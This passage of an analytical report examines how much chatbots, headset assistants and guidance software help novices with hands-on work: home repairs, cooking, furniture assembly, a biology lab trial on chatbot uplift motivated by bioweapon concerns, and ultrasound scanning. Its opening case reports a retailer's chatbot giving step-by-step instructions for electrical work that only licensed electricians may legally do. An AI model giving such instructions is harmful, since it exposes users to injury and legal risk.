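The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures by AI systems, includes a case with higher stakes. A customer in Queensland asked the chatbot of Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, how to replace the plug on an extension cord, and it gave six steps. The Queensland Government's *Don’t do your own electrical work* lists that job as electrical work, which only a licensed electrician may do there. The incident report mentions no injury, and Bunnings said it was taking the matter seriously.

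The lack of recorded injuries is only mildly reassuring. 6PR's *AI DIY trend putting Australian drivers at risk* (2026) reported that one in ten Australians use AI for complex car repairs, such as replacing brake pads. If that is roughly right, a high rate of serious accidents would probably have attracted attention by now. But a low rate could easily go unnoticed, because an investigator who finds a badly fitted brake pad may never learn where the instructions came from.

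### When an attempt is worth the risk

Whether advice is good enough to follow depends on how bad a failure would be. A simple calculation with illustrative figures shows this.

Let F be the professional's fee, which a successful repair saves, and T the cost of the owner's time and parts. Let D be the extra damage if the attempt fails, and p the chance of success. A success gains the owner F − T. A failure loses T + D, and the owner then pays the professional the fee that was due anyway. On average, the attempt gains

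p(F − T) − (1 − p)(T + D) = p(F + D) − (T + D).

This is above zero when p is greater than (D + T) / (F + D).

Suppose the fee is $200 and the time and parts cost $40. If a failed attempt to fix a dripping tap would do $50 of damage, the threshold is 90/250, or 36%, so the repair can be worth trying even when it will probably fail. For a job where failure would do $1,000 of damage, the threshold is 1,040/1,200, or about 87%. Advice that works 80% of the time saves an average of $110 on the first job and loses an average of $80 on the second.

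A gas boiler belongs far up this scale. *Man handed suspended sentence after illegal boiler replacement risks carbon monoxide leak* (2026), a notice from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a man who replaced a boiler and its flue without being registered for gas work. His work created an immediate danger of carbon monoxide leaking into the house, and a court ordered him to pay the homeowner £3,907. If D is that sum, the fee is £200 and costs are £40, the threshold is 96%. This leaves out injuries, and HSE's *Gas safety* page says that gas-related carbon monoxide poisoning kills about seven people a year. If a failed attempt has a one in a thousand chance of killing someone, and we value a life at $10 million, D rises by $10,000 and the threshold rises to about 99%.

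The calculation also assumes that the owner will notice a failure. A badly repaired tap drips, and the owner calls a plumber. Carbon monoxide has no colour or smell, so a badly repaired boiler can heat the house while it poisons the people inside, and the owner will count the repair as a success. Someone who has fixed three taps with a chatbot's help has therefore learned something about its advice on taps, but three boiler repairs without incident may just have been luck.

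People are also poor judges of p. Registered Gas Engineer's *DIY overconfidence fuels risks, say Gas Safe Register* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 British adults. One in 20 thought they could install a gas boiler, and 38% had regretted taking on a job they weren't qualified for. The problem is older than chatbots. In a survey published by the energy company Centrica (2021), three in ten people had got a DIY job wrong and had to call in a professional.

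Professionals sometimes fail too, although the formula assumes that they never do. Technical Safety BC's *Single-Family Home Damaged Following Incorrect Thermostat Installation* (2023) describes a Canadian contractor who caused two small fires by connecting two thermostats meant for a low-energy circuit to a 120-volt one. Allowing for such mistakes lowers the threshold a little, because hiring someone also carries some risk.

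Under the formula, a chatbot could change what people attempt if it raises their chance of success above the threshold. Suppose a novice would succeed 60% of the time with a web search and 80% of the time with a chatbot. For the tap, both figures are above the threshold, so the job is worth trying either way, and the chatbot makes success more likely. For the boiler, both are too low. For a job where failure would do $300 of damage, the threshold is 68%, so the job is worth attempting only with the chatbot. We can't identify such jobs from the 991-question benchmark, because a mark of 3.3 out of 5 doesn't measure the chance of success.

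Many repairs can also be split into steps with very different risks. Measuring the Tahoe's battery would have taken an $8 meter and could have done almost no damage, so it was worth doing for even a 4% chance of solving the problem and avoiding a $200 fee. Even with a boiler, a novice can safely follow a chatbot's suggestion to replace the thermostat's batteries, but should ignore its advice on opening the gas valve.

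## Live guidance through a headset

A chatbot that only answers questions can't help with a mistake until the person notices it and asks. When FixBot left a step out of the Nintendo repair, the console's feet fell to the ground before its owner knew anything was missing. An assistant watching through a camera on his head might have warned him in time.

A headset assistant needs a list of the repair steps and has to work out from the video which step the person is on. It also has to spot mistakes and decide when to speak.

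### Following the work as it happens

The steps can come from a manual, a recipe or the model's training. *Proactive Assistant Dialogue Generation from Streaming Egocentric Videos* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that chooses at every frame of video whether to speak or stay silent. An AI judge rated its guidance 2.15 out of 5 without the recipe and 2.42 with it. Giving the model ten times as much visual detail per frame helped less. It became much better at describing what the person was doing, but its rating without the recipe rose only from 2.11 to 2.15.

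A single image often doesn't show which step somebody is on. A hand on a screwdriver could be putting a screw in or taking it out, so the software has to combine images over time and keep a record of finished steps. Some mistakes also can't be seen afterward. Once a tap is back together, the camera can't show whether it has a washer inside, so the assistant has to notice as the person skips the washer.

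Human instructors are selective about when they speak. In *FLUID*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied recordings of instructors who watched someone's work by video and talked them through it. When people had the recipe in advance, instructors made a necessary remark, such as giving the next instruction, after only 13% of completed steps. They made an optional remark, such as "nice" or "uh-huh", after another 18%, and said nothing after the remaining 70%. In a second set of recordings, where people relied on the instructor for every step, the figure for necessary remarks was 66%. An assistant that announced the next step whenever one ended would suit people who rely on it for every step, but it would annoy those who already have the recipe.

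Zhao and colleagues also devised a score for the timing of a warning. They mark the first sign of trouble (t_early), the moment when the evidence is clear (t_evid) and the moment when a warning stops being useful (t_latest). A correct warning at time t scores

1 − 0.7 × ((t_evid − t) / (t_evid − t_early))²

if it comes before the evidence is clear, and

√cos(π(t − t_evid) / (2(t_latest − t_evid)))

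if it comes afterwards. Outside those limits it scores zero. Suppose that someone reaches towards the wrong cable at 10 seconds, picks it up at 14 and plugs it in at 22. A warning at 14 seconds scores 1. Two seconds earlier it scores 0.83, because the person might still have chosen the right cable, and at 18 seconds it scores 0.84.

### Twelve students and four tasks

Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, tested a headset assistant on 12 students at an American university. The students made tea, pinwheel sandwiches and a dessert quesadilla, and applied a tourniquet, a tight band that stops severe bleeding from a limb. They did each task once with only its name and a brief goal, once with detailed paper instructions and once with the headset, in an order that varied from student to student.

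The headset was a Microsoft HoloLens 2, which displays text and images over the wearer's view of the room. With the laptop that ran the software, it cost $9,019. When a student chose a task, the software loaded its steps from a library prepared in advance. It moved to the next step when the camera images or the student's speech met preset conditions. If the student did a step out of order or took too long, the software started a conversation to check whether anything was wrong.

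The language model had a small part in this. It put the stored instructions into natural language and sorted the students' spoken replies into categories. The researchers also built two ways of tracking the current step. One captioned the objects in view and used GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, to match the captions to a step. The other, a conventional image classifier trained on these tasks, was more accurate.

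The table gives the results from Bellos and colleagues for first attempts at a task, then for attempts by students who had already done it once.

| Earlier attempt | Guidance this time | Success | Step errors | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unaided | 20% | 39% | 106 s |
| None | Paper | 29% | 18% | 144 s |
| None | Headset | 70% | 16% | 187 s |
| With headset | Unaided | 67% | 18% | 105 s |
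| With headset | Paper | 75% | 7% | 132 s |
| With paper | Unaided | 50% | 20% | 100 s |
| With paper | Headset | 80% | 5% | 187 s |
| Unaided | Paper | 60% | 25% | 98 s |
| Unaided | Headset | 100% | 0% | 217 s |

Paper instructions are the better baseline for measuring uplift, since anyone can print them. On first attempts, the headset raised the success rate by 41 percentage points over paper, but people took about 40 seconds longer with it. That delay hardly matters when making a sandwich, but it could matter a great deal when treating someone who is bleeding.

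The headset barely reduced step errors, from 18% with paper instructions to 16%. It may have prevented the particular mistakes that ruin a task, or part of the gap in task success may be due to chance.

### How far to believe the 70%

Twelve people is a very small sample compared with the 153 novices in a 2026 laboratory trial of AI help. The results also omit group sizes. Twelve students doing four tasks make 48 first attempts, or 16 per condition in a balanced design, but no whole number out of 16 gives 20%, 29% or 70%. Groups of 10 unaided, 7 with paper and 10 with the headset would fit every success rate in the table, with 2, 2 and 7 first-attempt successes respectively.

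If those were the sizes and the headset were no better than paper, chance would give the headset a lead this large about 12% of the time. With twice as many attempts and the same percentages, that would happen about 2% of the time. Both calculations treat the attempts as independent, but each student made several, so chance could produce such a lead more often than these figures suggest.

The scoring probably made the unaided students look worse than they were. Annotators counted any step done out of the recipe's order as a mistake, and these students had never seen the recipe. That may help explain why four in five unaided first attempts failed on a set of tasks that included making tea.

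The headset's effect on later attempts is even less certain. Students who began with the headset then succeeded unaided 67% of the time, compared with 50% for those who began with paper and 20% for those with no practice. Bellos and colleagues take the gain over no practice as a sign that the headset teaches well. But in the smallest groups that fit the percentages, 67% and 50% would be four students out of six and one out of two. Even a first attempt without guidance raised later success with paper from 29% to 60%.

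The students were lukewarm about the assistant, rating it 3.42 out of 5 for clarity and 3.00 for satisfaction. Its lowest mark was 2.67, for the relevance of its answers to their questions. A newer language model would probably raise that mark, since the assistant used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old when the paper came out.

It is less clear that a newer model would raise the success rate, because much of the benefit may have come from presenting the right instruction at the right time. Reading one stored step aloud each time the student said "next" might have worked about as well. The experiment didn't test this, so we can't tell how much the camera contributed.

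None of the four tasks involved diagnosis either. The researchers had chosen the procedure and written it down before the student put the headset on. For a machine with an unknown fault, somebody would first have to diagnose the fault and write the procedure.

### Matching furniture to its manual

An assistant for everyday use would have to follow manuals that nobody had prepared for it. *From Instructions to Assistance* (Toschi, Brunello and colleagues, 2026) tested this with YouTube videos of people assembling 53 pieces of IKEA furniture. The researchers matched 1,228 stretches of video to the steps in the manuals and asked eight open models questions about them. All eight models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card.

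The best model was right 57% of the time when asked whether the person had finished a step, compared with 50% for random guessing. The best score was 59% when models were asked whether either of two manual pages showed the current step. Several models did no better than chance on both questions.

In the third test, the models had to give the number of the current step from two pages that showed about four steps in total. Seven models scored between 14% and 24%, no better than guessing at random. MolMo, a model that can point to objects in an image, scored 80%.

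That score is hard to reconcile with MolMo's result on the two-page question, where it did no better than chance. Toschi and colleagues attribute its success partly to pointing. The format of the test may also have helped, because the two pages were the right one and the one after it. A model that always favoured the earlier page could have ruled out about half the steps without looking at the furniture.

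The test is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, which are far larger. It is relevant to factories and repair shops that won't send video of their work to an outside company and need a model that runs on their own computers.

### A timer that beats the models

Newer and larger models have also struggled to notice mistakes. *Speak When You See It* (Chen, 2026) examined two benchmarks built from videos of people cooking. Every five seconds, the software asks the model whether the person has finished the current step and, if not, whether they have made a mistake. An answer counts if it comes within 15 seconds of the right moment.

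Chen compared the models with a timer that did not use the video. It raised an alarm 25 seconds into every step and marked the step finished at 30 seconds. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed mistakes and false alarms, the timer scored 0.37 on one benchmark, where the best published result was 0.27.

The timer would be useless in a kitchen, and it didn't confirm any correct steps in time. It scored well on mistakes because the test allows a wide margin and people's mistakes tend to be annotated at predictable points. A score below the timer's is therefore not evidence that a model can recognize mistakes. To account for this, Chen calculated the best combinations of the two scores that a program could reach without the video. None of the twelve general-purpose models tested beat those combinations on one benchmark, and only Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max did on the other.

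False alarms were a large part of the problem because they accumulate over repeated checks. If a model wrongly reports a mistake in 5% of checks, a one-minute step with 12 checks has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Qwen3.8-Max raised a false alarm in 53% of the steps that people had done correctly, which is often enough that a novice would soon stop listening to it.

Training can reduce this. Chen trained a small model on pairs of moments from the same recording. Both moments came equally long after their steps began, but only one step was finished, so the model had to use the picture rather than the elapsed time to tell them apart. On a benchmark it had never trained on, it then confirmed 59% of correct steps in time, compared with 30% for the same base model trained with a different method. It was still much better at recognising finished steps than at recognising mistakes.

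The problem extends beyond cooking. *GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,458 videos covering cooking, fitness and the handling of objects. Chen found that a program that never spoke would have matched or beaten 11 of the 13 published results on the benchmark's measures of when to speak.

Zhao and colleagues tested a commercial product, Google's Gemini 3.8 Live, on their recordings of human instructors. It averaged 0.06 on the timing score for unprompted remarks in one set of recordings and 0.02 in the other. A remark with the wrong content counted as zero. The human instructors scored 0.92 and 0.88.

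The scoring favors the human instructors, because the researchers took the correct remarks and timings from them. Another expert might have spoken at different moments and scored lower. But the researchers also tested Gemini with help that a real user couldn't give. When they told it exactly when to speak, its score in the first set rose from 0.06 to 0.26. When they also told it what had just happened, its score reached 0.35. So bad timing explains much of the failure, but even with the right cue Gemini often gave the wrong advice or gave it too late.

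Making an assistant talk more is a poor remedy for bad timing. Zhao and colleagues built an assistant that made 1.3 unprompted remarks a minute and scored 0.05 on timing. A version with fewer restraints made 14.8 remarks a minute and scored 0.12, but 62% of its remarks repeated earlier ones, and it talked over the user for most of the time the user was speaking.

### Repairs by conversation

The people in recorded videos can't respond to advice. In two studies, an AI assistant talked 20 people through a real repair, and the results were better. The assistant in *Empowering Novice Users with AI* draws on manuals and Reddit threads to help owners of the VanMoof S3 electric bicycle. Its users repaired components successfully, reported little mental strain and rated their satisfaction at 87 out of 100.

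In *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026), the repair involved crocodile clips, and its steps depended on what the person found. Nineteen of the 20 participants finished it. A status lamp showed when the repair had worked, so this job, like the sprinkler, was easy to check.

These results suggest that a conversation is enough for some repairs if the person can describe what they see. Neither the satisfaction score nor the completion rate measures uplift.

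### When the user can't see the mistake

Blind users depend more on a chatbot's description of a part than sighted novices do, because they have to check it by touch, while a sighted novice can often see that it is wrong. Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Instructions*, watched seven blind people use product manuals with the AI tools they normally relied on. Most used Be My AI, an app that used GPT-4 to describe photographs at the time of the study, in mid-2025.

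The participants tried to assemble part of a desk organiser and a ring light, then to set a lamp timer and an alarm clock. The researchers then put faults in the timer and the clock for them to find. Each person had four times as long as sighted testers had needed. Counting the fault-finding separately, there were 42 attempts, and one succeeded without help. A former carpenter put the ring light together in ten minutes.

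Reddy and colleagues judged that 64% of the AI replies confidently stated made-up details, such as a slider that the alarm clock didn't have. Even when people asked for features they could feel, about 80% of replies referred to colours, labels or figures. Sending a photograph of the product often made the guidance worse, because the app described the picture instead of answering the question.

When participants got stuck, a researcher gave them different instructions, which described how each part felt and how to hold it, gave one action at a time, and ended with a check, such as feeling that only one panel was in each slot. Participants made nearly 80% fewer requests for clarification than with the AI tools. The tasks were therefore possible without sight, and poor instructions caused much of the difficulty.

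The failure rate doesn't apply to sighted people, who can follow a diagram and catch many of these errors. But someone reaching behind a washing machine also can't easily see what they're touching for a minute or two, so "the round plug below the hose" would help them more than "the blue connector".

### Glasses and live cameras in late 2026

By late 2026, companies were selling hardware for live guidance to consumers. In November, Google opened pre-orders for glasses designed by Warby Parker and Gentle Monster and engineered by Samsung. *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair* (Izadi, 2026) lists a 12-megapixel camera and hands-free help from Gemini. The wearer starts a conversation by tapping the frame or saying "Hey Gemini", according to *Google is officially entering its 'Hey Gemini' era* (Schenck, 2026).

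These glasses have no display. Rutherford (2026), in *The first batch of Android XR smartglasses made me rethink my stance*, warmed to the idea after trying them, though a first impression doesn't show how well they guide repairs. A display would clearly help with repairs because software could put an arrow on the right valve instead of describing it. Google's partner XREAL sells wired glasses with a display and a 70-degree field of view. *XREAL AURA* (Izadi, 2026) presents them as a device for working, watching and playing. For workplaces, Viture and Nvidia announced safety glasses called Helix in June, and *Useful AI* (Diaz, 2026) reports that they offer AI help with "assisted workflows".

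There is little independent evidence on smart glasses. *Egocentric Co-Pilot* (2026) compared several commercial glasses with the researchers' own prototype on the same everyday tasks, and outside raters judged the recordings. The prototype did better, so the commercial glasses were not making full use of the available models. But the researchers had an interest in that result, and they did not test the commercial glasses in live use.

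The software changed again on 2 December, when Google released Gemini 4 Live. *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) advertises "proactive video", which presumably lets the assistant comment on what the camera shows without waiting for a question. Gemini 4 Live is available in the Gemini app and in Search, and it replies more than three times as fast as before, according to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times* (McNeal, 2026). Faster replies should help when a warning is useful for only a few seconds. But its predecessor, Gemini 3.8 Live, also failed at choosing when to speak and what to advise, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the new version yet.

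## A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The headset experiment involved 12 students and tasks that took a few minutes. In a much larger trial, 153 novices were given eight weeks of difficult manual work in a biology laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned them to use either web search alone or web search plus the leading chatbots of mid-2025, so the comparison directly measures the uplift from the chatbots.

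The trial grew out of concern about biological weapons. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Nobody knew how much such a model would help an untrained person do laboratory work. The researchers used low-risk materials. Their results also bear on home repair, where a novice must also turn a chatbot's advice into manual work.

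### Five tasks without instructions

The trial ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over 39 four-hour sessions. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

For each of five tasks, participants received a goal but no procedure. They had to find a method, learn how the equipment worked, and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

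The web group could use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, and read forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked chatbots, AI summaries in search results and messaging apps. The chatbot group had the same web resources plus models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the usual safety filters. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots before group assignments were known.

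The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them, because two coordinators had labeled the samples with code numbers and mixed the groups together. Hong and colleagues had also registered their main measure in advance, so they could not switch to a more favorable one later. Four people in the web group admitted to using AI tools occasionally, but excluding those four did not change any conclusion.

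### Four successes against five

The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a low-risk virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). If chatbots made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur by chance about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

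The success rates for each task come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

| Task | Web search only | Web search and chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Joining pieces of DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
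| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |

Chatbots seemed to help most with cell culture, or growing cells. In the chatbot group 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the web group, and the chatbot group succeeded about six days sooner on average. The P value for the difference in success rates was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. This is weaker evidence than it looks because Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately. If chatbots had no effect on any of the tasks, and the tests were independent, there would be about a 22% chance of getting at least one P value this low.

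The gap was clearer among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (79.7% versus 62.5%, P = 0.025). But leaving people out after random assignment can bias a comparison, because those who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of the other.

The chatbot group also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Still, chatbots probably helped people get started, which matters for a novice who might otherwise never open the machine.

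### What the trial could detect

Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, which they had not planned in advance. They estimated that chatbots multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62.

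If 20 in 100 novices can do a task with web search, the best estimate is that 28 could do it with chatbots, with an interval from 15 to 52. Chatbots might therefore do some harm, make no difference or double the success rate, but they are unlikely to triple it. The probability that they raise it at all is about 86%, so it is a mistake to cite the trial as proof that chatbots don't help.

The trial was even less able to detect modest effects on its main measure. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% in the web group and 40.4% in the chatbot group. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference 90% of the time. But with only five successes in the web group, the chatbot group would have needed 13, or 17%, for a statistically significant lead. If chatbots had doubled the rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, about ten people in the chatbot group would have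 finished, and the trial would probably have found no significant difference.

Hong and colleagues put the chance of detecting a doubling of the odds at about 36%. By a standard approximation, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

Active Site notes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. Going by the percentages in the table, about 14 people in the chatbot group produced the virus, compared with about 9 in the group without chatbots. Only 4 of those 14 had also completed the DNA task, compared with 5 of the 9. The chatbot group therefore did better at the last core task but worse on the combined measure.

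### How participants used the chatbots

People in the chatbot group sent an average of 23 prompts a day and used chatbots more than any single website. The models could interpret photographs, but 40% of the group never uploaded an image.

Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey some skills better than text, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. FixBot's advice to tighten screws until they are snug has the same weakness.

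Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people who had chatbots came to think that the chatbots helped less, while people without them became more convinced that chatbots would have helped.

Chatbots gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often recommended the wrong materials for the DNA task. People with chatbots made their first requests for materials sooner than the web group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often.

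### Forecasts that were too high

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions from 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) before the results were known.

The median forecast was that 12% of the web group and 27% of the chatbot group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, but they also greatly overestimated how much the chatbots would help.

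The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people would succeed with a chatbot. Four of 77 did, which gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 13%, far below the 27% they had forecast. Their median forecasts also imply that chatbots would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's 95% interval for that ratio on the core tasks (0.24 to 2.62). Much of their error came from underestimating how hard the work was for novices, whatever help they had.

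### Larger gains on written problems

Novices gained much more from chatbots when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to chatbots raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

The paper's headline result is that novices with chatbots were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This appears to be an odds ratio, since 17% is only about three and a half times 5%. Either way, the effect is large, and the interval is well above 1.

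Most novices with chatbots in the laboratory trial could not finish the work, although novices with chatbots did better than experts without them on a written test of practical virology knowledge. On that test, novices scored 28% with chatbots and 5% without, while experts who could use the web but not chatbots scored 22%.

The sample was small, although there were many questions. Ten people did most of the shorter written tests, and 47 others, with scientific or technical backgrounds, typically did one longer task each. As in the laboratory, the participants knew whether they had chatbots.

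Chatbots didn't help on one long task, where people with them scored 53% and people without them scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they had given everyone the scientific paper that the task was based on. Mistakes in the instructions and refusals by some models make the result less reliable, but the explanation is plausible. It matches the complaint that FixBot adds little when iFixit already has a good repair guide.

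Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49% and novices with chatbots scored 25%. The novices missed correct answers that the models could have given them, perhaps because they asked the wrong question or trusted their own judgement over a better reply.

A gap between written scores and practical results also appears when no novices are involved. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a study of AI systems that designed, ran and analysed experiments with an atomic-force microscope, an instrument that maps surfaces with a fine probe. Systems that answered questions well were not reliably competent in the laboratory, and poor questions from inexperienced users can't explain that result.

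Some of the gap may come from the tests themselves. According to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026), benchmarks built from figures in scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images of everyday laboratory work. Professionals seem to notice the difference too. A 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, covered in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

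### The red button at Los Alamos

Chatbots had a better result in a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a three-day procedure with bacteria. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model and the web finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the web.

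With groups this small, the chatbot group would lead by at least that much about 26% of the time by chance alone. Staff also helped people who got stuck, so the success rates do not show what novices could do unaided.

The preparations produced the most useful finding for live assistants. The researchers first tried a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and speech, expecting it to suit beginners better than text. People found it distracting and mostly went back to written instructions. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. Switching to o1, used through text, seemed to solve this, but its long replies slowed people down.

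A wrong answer in a written test loses a mark, but *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, argues that a confident mistake at the bench can waste hours and make unsafe improvisation more likely. An instruction to press a nonexistent button is easy to recognize as wrong, but someone who receives the wrong material may not discover the mistake until several days of work have failed.

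### Why the chatbots helped so little

The results for individual tasks in the 153-person trial do not fit well with some readers' conclusion that chatbots cannot replace tacit knowledge. Chatbots seemed to help most with cell culture, which depends heavily on clean handling and a trained eye. They did not help with the DNA task, which required people to choose the right materials from written information before doing anything by hand. The popularity of YouTube does support these readers' view, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, also counts limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for non-experts.

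When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues expected the opposite, assuming that chatbots would raise success from 58.5% to 85.5% in the DNA task but only from 53% to 58% in cell culture.

If missing tacit knowledge was the main obstacle, repeating the trial with current models should show little improvement, especially on tasks that depend on handling. Better demonstrations might help more, and so might software that corrects a person's movements during the work, as guided ultrasound does.

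Wrong answers better explain the failures on the DNA task. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went back through the participants' chatbot conversations and laboratory notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). The original analysis suggested that 56 people in the chatbot group had requested the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, so manual skill seemed to be the main problem.

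But many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that 27 people used the wrong materials in their last attempt, including four whose requests the original analysis had already marked wrong. Another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked, of whom 12 (41%) succeeded.

The true success rate at the manual stage could be lower, because people who chose the right materials may also have worked more carefully. Bad advice from chatbots helps explain why having one gave people no advantage, but not why the web group found the task just as hard.

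If this explanation is right, newer models should greatly improve results on the DNA task, provided they give the right advice. Sixty of the 77 people in the chatbot group requested materials. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes in the transcripts.

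Participants may also have asked poor questions. A novice may not know which detail matters, recognise a bad answer or think of a useful follow-up. Some evidence supports this explanation, since 40% of participants never uploaded an image and models outscored their users on written tests. But people who used chatbots more, or uploaded more images, were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because people who are struggling may send more messages, and many vague questions may help less than one good one.

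If poor questions were the main problem, participants in a repeat trial should do better when they get better training or use models that cope better with vague requests. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models handled low-quality prompts much better than mid-2025 models, so some of this difficulty may already be disappearing.

Current models still sometimes need a hint that a novice could not give. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested whether AI systems could choose a laboratory's next experiment from its existing records. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but each met only about 41% of the grading criteria across 20 tasks. One-sentence hints showed that the systems had relevant knowledge they were not using. An expert might give such a hint without thinking about it.

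Others blamed the age of the models. This overlaps with the previous two explanations, since a newer model could make fewer mistakes and understand poorly asked questions better. If they are right, repeating the trial with newer models should show gains across most tasks, even if the participants have no more training. But age alone can't explain why chatbots helped so much more with written problems, because Zhang and colleagues used many of the same models.

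Wrong answers are the best-supported explanation, but only for the DNA task. So few people in either group succeeded at virus production or RNA measurement that the results for those tasks don't favor any one explanation.

### No published repeat yet

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with current models. Active Site says it is committed to running one. The AI developer Reflection is in the early stages of its own laboratory trials, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

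Trials like this have trouble keeping up with new models. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's authors, wrote for METR that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, but Righetti considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. He recommends running a new trial every six months. Medical trials lag too. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the median randomised trial in medicine tested a model released 21 months earlier.

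After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters expected 7% of a chatbot group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. In a group of 77, 7% would be about five people, only one more than in 2025, so a repeat of the same size could miss a real improvement on the main measure. If the web group's success rate on the DNA task were again 18% and the chatbot group's rose to about a third, the repeat would have a somewhat better than even chance of detecting the difference.

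## Nurses taking heart scans with software guidance

Chatbots made little measurable difference to the novices in the biology laboratory, but other software has helped novices with an expert manual task. Nurses who had never used an ultrasound machine took usable pictures of the heart by following instructions on its screen. The software is a specialised image model that takes in ultrasound images and produces a quality score and an instruction for moving the probe. Unlike a chatbot, it can't answer questions or suggest a procedure.

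### Why the pictures are hard to take

An ultrasound probe sends sound into the body and builds a picture from the echoes. Bone and air block the sound, so anyone scanning a heart has to aim between the ribs and around the lungs. The picture shows a thin slice of the moving heart, and doctors need slices at standard angles to judge the chambers and valves.

The operator can slide, tilt and rotate the probe, and small errors matter. A tilt of 5 degrees moves the slice about 1 cm at a depth of 12 cm (12 × tan 5° = 1.05), enough to miss the centre of a valve 2 cm across.

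Sonographers, the specialists who take these scans, usually train for years. Even a basic bedside heart scan typically takes 20 to 30 practice sessions to learn (Kumar, Baum and colleagues, 2025, *Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning*). Much of the skill is tacit. For example, a sonographer may correct a blurred picture by turning their wrist but be unable to explain the movement.

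### How the software guides the hand

*Utility of a deep-learning algorithm to guide novices to acquire echocardiograms* (Narang, Bae and Hong, 2021) describes a system from the Californian company Caption Health. Fifteen sonographers scanned people of varied build and heart condition, producing over five million data points that paired images with the probe's position and angle. Sonographers and cardiologists then added about 500,000 labels that rated the images or suggested corrections. The model could therefore learn from the sonographers' movements and pick up skills that nobody had put into words.

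The model has about seven million parameters, a thousandth as many as the smaller of the two Qwen models that did badly at reading gauges. It runs on the ultrasound machine and needs no sensor on the probe. It estimates from each image whether the picture is good enough for diagnosis, how far the probe is from the best position and angle, and which of 81 corrections would help.

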